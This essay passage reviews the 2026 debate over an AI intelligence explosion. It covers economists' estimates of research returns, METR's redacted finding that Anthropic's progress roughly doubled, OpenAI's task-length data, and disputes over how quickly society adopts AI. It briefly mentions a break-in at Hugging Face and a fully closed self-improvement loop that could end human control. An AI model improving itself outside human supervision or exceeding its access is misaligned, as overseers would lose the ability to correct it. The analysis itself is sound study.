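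Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, which the equation assumes. In the example with r = 1.5, each doubling needs 59 percent more labour than the last to take the same time, but the AI workforce grows by 100 percent, so progress speeds up. To rule out acceleration, Garicano and Imas would need to show that the difficulty rises faster than the supply of AI labour.

The same progress may point to either outcome, depending on which inputs economists count. Suppose AI software doubles in quality three times while the number of researchers doubles twice and total research spending, including chips, doubles four times. An economist who counts researchers gets r, the number of quality doublings per doubling of input, as 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 and expects an explosion. One who counts spending gets 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and expects progress to fade. Forethought counted researchers, as did Ho and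 Whitfill, while Garicano and Imas counted spending. For their threshold, Cunningham and colleagues assume that the supply of people and chips stays fixed, but the spending data come from years when both grew.

The higher estimate is closer to the truth if software would have improved almost as much had companies hired the same people but bought no new chips. The lower one is closer if most of the researchers' ideas needed larger machines. Companies could find out by giving similar teams the same chips and different amounts of AI labour, then comparing how much each team improved the software. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which Chan and colleagues say economists need to know to estimate r properly.

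## The dispute over whether the acceleration has begun

In 2026, the heads of several AI companies said the singularity had begun or was close. The best evidence comes from a partly redacted study of one company, Anthropic. It suggests that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. That would be an acceleration, but an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

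### Who said that the singularity had begun

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had been saying since January that the singularity had begun. According to Axios, he repeated the claim in the summer: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the podcast "Relentless" that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful in May, when he told a company conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

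Journalists defined the singularity differently. Axios called it the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition, it had arrived by 2025, when AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Google's Gemini by 1 percent. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself. That is a much stronger claim, and Axios noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. The reason Musk gave fits neither definition, because it concerns how capable AI is, not how quickly it is improving.

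Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious machines as "made up". Nvidia profits from excitement about AI, so he had no obvious commercial reason to play down the singularity. But he also opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, and people who fear a singularity are the most likely to want a slowdown.

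Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity". Without a definition, no evidence could prove them wrong. He tried several meanings and thought none of them fitted, since the promised age of abundance had not come and people could still switch the systems off. He does not expect a singularity this decade. Riemer and Peter, the Sydney academics who object that a language model's weights are fixed, thought the break-in at Hugging Face showed bad security at OpenAI, not an emerging superintelligence.

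Nick Bostrom took a position in between, seeing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinking that AI still lacked the ability to keep learning. He compared working with it to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also compared the singularity to a black hole, where someone falling in crosses the point of no return without noticing anything unusual. If he is right, how life feels at an AI company is weak evidence of whether the singularity has begun, and the question needs measurements.

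### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi that quotes METR's report at length, says METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

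METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

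METR's overall judgement was less precise than this interval. It estimated that the current pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3. A confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the chance that the tests are a poor guide to what the models can do.

Part of the increase came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The company finished training three of them between July and October. Before METR included the newest internal scores, Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

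METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious explanation, had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic used more computing power than before, but this had been true in earlier years too. Tripling computing power every year can explain steady progress, but computing power would have to start growing faster to explain a doubling of the pace.

METR then guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, since 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that other causes, such as a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but could not easily explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI assistance as the cause, since the scores began to rise faster at about the time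 Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also found that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report gave poor support for the report's conclusions, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

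Salvaggio calls the November report "commissioned by Anthropic", which may mislead readers. Anthropic started the project and invited METR. But Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR depends on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

The redactions are a more serious problem. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is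 a plausible reason for secrecy, but outsiders must now rely on METR's judgement, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence.

### How solid is the doubling?

METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods and sets of tests, and with particular models left out. Almost every version still gave a pace about twice as fast.

Toby Ord accepts the scores but interprets them differently. Claude Mythos, the large model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors. Such a run usually produces a single jump in ability, which makes a trend line through the scores look steeper even if the pace before and after the jump is similar. After allowing for the jump, Ord estimated that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied mainly on other evidence,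 and that the test scores were the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR, but outsiders cannot see that evidence and so cannot use it to decide between 1.4 and 1.9.

In the documentation for Mythos, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. It had interviewed the people responsible, who had received little help from the weaker AI models of the time. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. If both are right, people started the acceleration and AI became its main cause within about a year. The 80 percent figure applies to October 2026, not the whole period.

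Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies. Ramez Naam found in the spring that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the industry, because earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. But the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and says he came away convinced.

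METR ruled out only spending on computing power for training as the cause. Garicano and Imas, the economists who think that ideas in AI are getting harder to find, looked at a broader range of inputs, including spending. Their analysis suggests that faster growth in these inputs explains much of the acceleration, but it doesn't show how much came from AI. Both findings could be correct if Anthropic spent much more on experiments, staff and running its AI agents while its training runs grew at the usual rate.

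METR's figures all come from well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade, so Salvaggio's doubt that gains on checkable tasks will spread to other work applies here too. But such tasks could also understate progress. Improvement in mathematics test scores has not sped up much, according to 80,000 Hours, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

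The report changed some minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report moved him a long way towards expecting superintelligence within one or two years. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The surveys up to 2023 did not find such changes of opinion about acceleration and timing, but these changes come from a small group of specialists who already took the danger seriously.

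### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In an August risk report, it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5. Zinner (2026) traces its later statements in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met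 this threshold".

The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner notes, because the company based its determination on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models. The determination is therefore partly a forecast, and it also fits METR's numbers, in which the part of the speed-up due to AI is somewhat less than a doubling if the central figures are taken literally.

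Anthropic has incentives both to declare the threshold met and to avoid doing so. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its research is accelerating. But the declaration also brings expensive obligations and invites regulators to ask about them. When Anthropic made the declaration, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work in the company's chart but completed none of it autonomously; people supervised even the work it led.

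### Fifteen-minute tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI released more detail in September, when it reported how often its models completed real tasks from its own research without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. The models succeeded on only 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Based on these figures, the longest tasks that the models could complete 80 percent of the time over the first seven months of 2026 were those that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the period.

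Google later published a similar chart, and OpenAI updated its own in November. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these charts with forecasts and with METR's time horizon, the length of coding task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. The table combines the figures from his two articles.

| Estimate | Length of task at 80 percent success |
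|---|---|
| Google, internal tasks | 9 minutes |
| OpenAI, research tasks, January to July 2026 | About 15 minutes |
| OpenAI, November update, adjusted by Naam | 16 minutes |
| METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 3 to 4 hours |
| Converted from Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra | About 11 hours |
| Forecast for July 2026 in the *AI 2027* scenario | About 11 hours |

Naam raised OpenAI's November figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the models' tools. Even with that increase, he calculates that estimates converted from Epoch's index are 33 times the figure for OpenAI's real tasks.

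Part of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR records how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold, or less than two doublings. That would put real research only a little behind the benchmarks.

Naam's evidence about growth is therefore more important than the gap itself. He reports that OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the gap will widen. But researchers may hand over messier work as they learn to trust the models. A task that takes a person 15 minutes in October could then be harder for an AI than a 15-minute task from January, so the measured length could stay flat while the models improved.

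The same scenario can therefore look too cautious or far too bold, depending on the measure. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a rapid path to superintelligence. It places the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in early 2027, so on that measure reality is a few months ahead of the scenario. But Naam estimates that the original forecast for the length of real research tasks was more than a hundred times too high.

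### Why the figures can all be correct

The share of work that AI leads does not measure the speed of progress. If Claude instantly finishes 26 of a project's 100 equal, sequential tasks, the project goes only about 1.35 times as fast, because of the bottleneck that Thorstad described. If Claude takes as long as a person would on those 26 tasks, the project goes no faster. Research could also go twice as fast without Claude leading any of the work, if Claude halved the time people needed for every task. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from this kind of assistance.

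A similar calculation shows that the 12-fold gains employees reported are consistent with a company that moves twice as fast. If people work 12 times as fast on 55 percent of the work that progress requires and no faster on the rest, the overall pace doubles. The employees may also have counted low-value work. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) distinguished the time AI saves from the value it adds. Its example was a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken her a long time, so the saving looks large. But if she would never have built it without AI, the time saved greatly overstates the benefit to her research.

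People also confuse a higher level with a rising rate. On Epoch's index, about five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80 percent time horizon. If the best score rises by 15 points every year, that time horizon doubles three times a year, and each new model astonishes its users even though the pace of progress, measured in points or in doublings, has not changed. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* made a related complaint in May, when a new point on METR's chart caused alarm. The chart showed what Mythos could do half the time, which is little evidence of whether anyone could rely on it.

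Public data show some acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures of AI capability and found that three had sped up, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no change. Models attempting those tasks get only five tries and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training, and Epoch also had little early data for this measure. The acceleration began well before October 2025 and came from a new way of training models, so it is not evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

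The growth of a total can speed up even when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total would have grown faster even if each company had kept to its usual rate. An index of the best AI models could accelerate in the same way when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

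Of these tests, only the one by Kirgis and colleagues had people who did not work for an AI company judge the quality of AI's research, and they clearly rejected both papers. This result doesn't refute METR's estimate, because agents that do all the engineering but choose experiments badly could still double the pace at a company where people choose the experiments. It does count against the belief that those people will soon be unnecessary. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the internal models that METR studied.

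### Results that would decide it

Ord and METR make different predictions about Anthropic's next models. Suppose that the company's index used to rise by 10 points a year and has risen by 19 in the past year. METR would expect it to rise by at least 19 more in the coming year. Ord would attribute 5 of the 19 points to a single jump in model size, and so would expect a rise of about 14 unless there is another jump. Results from a few more models of similar size would show which prediction is closer. Outsiders will also be able to check some of the hidden scores if Anthropic releases the three internal models.

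An intelligence explosion requires the multiplier itself to grow. If METR returned in a year and found Anthropic still improving at twice the old rate, AI would have given the company a large but constant advantage. If it found four times the old rate, with computing power and staff growing no faster than before, that would be strong evidence of a feedback loop. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

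Naam estimates that the present loop is far too weak to sustain itself, and OpenAI's monthly figures could show that he is wrong. If task length doubled three times within a year, from 16 minutes to about two hours, on work of similar difficulty, the benchmarks would look like a good early guide to real research. If it were still below half an hour while test scores kept climbing, Naam's view that benchmarks mislead would be much harder to dispute. OpenAI would need to publish how the mix of tasks had changed, since otherwise either side could attribute an unwelcome result to that change.

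The test by Kirgis and colleagues would be more convincing if it used newer models and reviewers who didn't know which papers came from an AI. If the agents' papers then did as well as the human researchers' papers, sceptics could no longer point to judgement as the part of research that AI cannot do. If reviewers again clearly rejected the agents' papers, even though the newer models scored far higher on every benchmark, that would suggest that the measured acceleration has not yet reached the work people find hardest to hand over.

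## The dispute over what would change outside the laboratories

A singularity in Vinge's sense requires human affairs to change faster than people can follow. AI software could begin to improve ten times as fast without that happening. A company could release a much better model every week while hospitals, power stations and parliaments went on as before. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) therefore treats rapid self-improvement, superintelligence and the rapid transformation of society as separate predictions.

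By July 2026, the economist Noah Smith thought that machines more intelligent than people had arrived without transforming much. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (2026), he wrote that most people used AI daily but lived "basically the same lives", that employment had not been significantly disrupted, and that productivity growth was only decent. Some of the people he discussed blamed governance and other frictions, while others suspected that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

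### A century of progress in ten years

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect much faster change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. People would walk on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. Because human thought would not speed up, they compare the effect to living through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

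MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by measuring AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much as all the AI systems in use. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run each year. Multiplied together, these trends would support 25 times as many AI researchers every year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Their claim that AI effort is growing 600 times faster compares the two growth rates (2,400 percent and 4 percent), not the amounts of research.

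At first this growth hardly affects total research effort, because AI contributes so little of it. But if AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would rise from 1 percent of human research effort to 100 percent in less than a year and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and their calculation covers the ten years after that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold in ten years, nearly doubling every year, to produce a century of progress in that time. Their estimate allows for duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A rough calculation that ignores duplication gives a similar answer. If human effort keeps growing by 4 percent a year, the next hundred years will contain about 1,240 times as much research as this year. If effort doubles every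 year instead, ten years will contain about 1,020 times as much (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512).

Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario goes far beyond this. In it, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, and AI doesn't set off a feedback loop in software, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Someone who agrees with Naam that the self-improvement loop is weak could therefore still expect a century of progress in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the software loop only about an even chance of producing accelerating progress. However, the conservative scenario also requires a thousandfold increase in the computing power for running AI, so it depends on chip factories and power stations from the beginning.

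### Experiments and factories

The calculation so far assumes that research takes only thinking, but most sciences also need physical experiments and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this will slow progress, and give human drug trials as an example of work that is hard to speed up. To allow for such delays, they suppose that making a century of progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, ten times their rounded estimate without the delays. A ten-million-fold increase would still be a thousand times this requirement.

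This allowance is the weakest step in the argument because it assumes that enough thought can make up for slow experiments. If a test takes five years, a million researchers must wait as long as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most informative experiments and analyzing the data. Researchers could also reuse old data, run more experiments in parallel and replace some with simulations.

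They also point out that overall progress is an average, so the slowest field does not limit it. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance much faster than drug development and particle physics. This is true, but it makes the prediction less informative about ordinary life. Suppose that in one decade half of all fields make 190 years of progress and the other half make ten. The average is a century of progress, but if the slow half includes medicine, housing and transport, most people will see only as much change as in an ordinary decade.

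Factories are another constraint. An opinion article in News India Times, *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*, reports a historian's calculation that the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, for only 4 percent. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed history, the whole project lasts about three months. Brilliant physicists might have finished their calculations in that time, but builders could hardly have built the plants.

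MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to remove this constraint eventually. Factories have always needed human workers, so adding machines brought smaller and smaller gains. Once AI and robots can replace nearly all workers, they can build more robots, factories and power plants, and use those to build still more. Output might double every few years or even every few months. They call this an industrial explosion, and accept that it would begin gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They also admit that today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. The fastest changes in the physical world therefore depend on progress in robotics that has not yet happened.

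### Why adoption might take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. The two computer scientists, known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, base their forecast on how earlier technologies spread. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and that institutions will shape its effects, as they did with earlier inventions. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

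They separate three things that forecasters often treat as one. A method is a technical advance, such as the large language model. A product, such as a coding agent, turns the method into something people can use. Adoption is people's decision to use the product, and it spreads gradually through the economy. Each has its own limits on speed, so faster progress in methods does not bring equally fast change in how people work.

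Their framework also has a fourth and slowest stage, adaptation, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. Narayanan illustrated it with the electrification of factories in a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they realised electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently, and governments passed new labour laws. The process took 40 years. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has not really started, even in software engineering.

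Steam power raised productivity even more slowly. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

Safety is another reason for delay. Doctors need to know that a tool is reliable before they depend on it, whereas a programmer can discard bad code and try again. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor found that AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis in hospital patients often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took much longer than their developers expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

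These precedents may exaggerate the delay. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electricity, whereas AI could help managers redesign their organisations. New companies could also organise themselves around AI and take customers from older ones. But AI cannot give a hospital ten years of safety records, and a parliament may take as long as ever to agree on a law. The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues classify generative AI as a technology that makes research more efficient, as the compound microscope did, but they note that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

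### A new drug, stage by stage

The table uses the development of an imaginary cancer drug to show where the delays arise. The times are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the third column assumes AI that does the intellectual work as well as any expert and much faster.

| Stage | Today | With very capable AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a compound | 3 years | 3 months | Making and screening samples |
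| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | 1 year | Waiting for cells and animals to respond |
| Human trials | 6 years | 4 years | Recruiting patients and following their health |
| Regulatory review | 1 year | 6 months | Official judgement and legal procedure |
| Total | 12 years | 5 years 9 months | |

The design stage becomes 12 times as fast, but the whole process becomes only about twice as fast. AI could shorten the trials by finding suitable patients sooner and removing the gaps between phases, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether a patient's tumour returns. After approval, the manufacturer still has to produce enough of the drug, perhaps in a new factory, and doctors and insurers have to accept it.

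AI could increase the number of new drugs much more than it speeds up the development of each one. Suppose 100 compounds enter trials each year and ten succeed. If AI doubled the success rate and companies ran three times as many trials, 60 would succeed. But those trials would need three times as many patients, doctors and hospital places.

Running more trials at once would not fully replace running them in sequence, because researchers use the results of one generation of drugs to design the next. A century allows about eight generations at 12 years each, while a decade allows fewer than two at 5 years and 9 months each. Medicine would therefore probably not make a century of progress in a decade, which is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that drug development would lag behind other fields.

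Some of these delays result from choices. In 2020, companies took Covid-19 vaccines from design to emergency approval in less than a year, partly by overlapping the trial phases and starting production before the results came in. Governments could allow similar shortcuts for other medicines. But the vaccine trials also produced results quickly because so many people were catching the disease. A drug meant to prevent dementia would take years to show a benefit under any rules.

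### How each side answers the other

The two works appeared in March and April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor set out to state a worldview, not to answer their opponents point by point. The blogger Scott Alexander replied with "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", and oliviahelens later wrote in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay was popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that explains the essay's popularity, it is not evidence about how quickly AI will spread.

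Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, made a better objection in his 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He agreed that change might take decades but said that something on the scale of electricity still seemed "pretty abnormal". Narayanan did not dispute the scale. He disagreed with the technologists about timing. Earlier in the interview, he had explained that so much has to go right between a more capable model and a useful product that the effects will take "decades, not months or years".

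The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of a sudden takeoff, but Narayanan qualified that position in his 2026 talk. He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He wanted people to take that possibility seriously, though he was not "losing sleep over it". He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

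In September, after Anthropic published its chart of how much research Claude leads, Narayanan said he expected no sudden change even if AI came to do every well-defined task. He reasoned that people would keep the essential but hard-to-specify work between the tasks. He cited software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He made an exception for a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people. He thought this could end human control and that regulators should concentrate on preventing it.

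MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that AI might prove only as important as personal computers or the internet, a level of importance that Narayanan and Kapoor would call normal.

Both sides think institutions change slowly, but they draw opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this delays the effects of AI and gives people time to adjust, while MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it dangerous because new technologies could arrive before anyone has rules for them. Which conclusion is right depends on the technology. A new drug does little until thousands of doctors prescribe it, but a new biological weapon could do enormous harm if a single group used it. Slow adoption therefore offers the least protection against the inventions that people most need time to prepare for, though the group would still have to build and test the weapon.

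### Different views of history

In a 2025 study, Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement between the two groups to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technological progress follows over the long term.

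Confidence in acceleration is much older than computers. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His forecast failed. Modern forecasts rely on different evidence, so his failure doesn't refute them, but it shows how far a steady trend can mislead.

Fisher and Severini's account fits part of the dispute over adoption. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat research effort as the main driver of progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the reorganisation that follows an invention. Computer scientists have no special authority to choose between these readings of history, so Fisher and Severini have good reason to want a wider range of experts in the debate. But parts of the dispute can be measured. The electrification of factories would look like a poor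 guide to AI's effects if companies that rebuilt themselves around AI doubled their output within two or three years. If software teams still showed only moderate gains several years after AI began to write their code, the comparison would look like a good guide.

### Would an explosion make much difference?

Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate deserves so much attention. He argues that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. At the present rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and so to look superhuman whether or not progress accelerates.

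He also thinks that slowing AI down would achieve little if an explosion is possible. Halving the pace might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he does not believe governments could arrange one. He argues that human research on AI safety would fall behind immediately once an explosion began.

Smith underrates the value of delay. Five more years would give governments time to pass laws, hospitals time to test new tools, and safety researchers time to do much of their work before an explosion started. The singularity in Vinge's sense also depends on speed. If AI reaches the same level in 2040 instead of 2030, people have ten more years to understand it and change their institutions.

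Smith's argument about the economy is stronger. He argues that a technology usually has little effect on an industry until it is useful enough to adopt. Productivity then rises quickly, but the surge soon ends. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines that found this pattern, and calls the surges "little local Singularities". On this account, smooth growth in AI ability would not bring the smooth growth in output that many forecasters assume. A small improvement could transform an industry just below the threshold for adoption, while a large one could do almost nothing for an industry that had already made the switch. But faster progress in AI would also push many industries past their thresholds at about the same time, and a government that could manage the upheaval in one industry might not be able to manage it in twenty at once.
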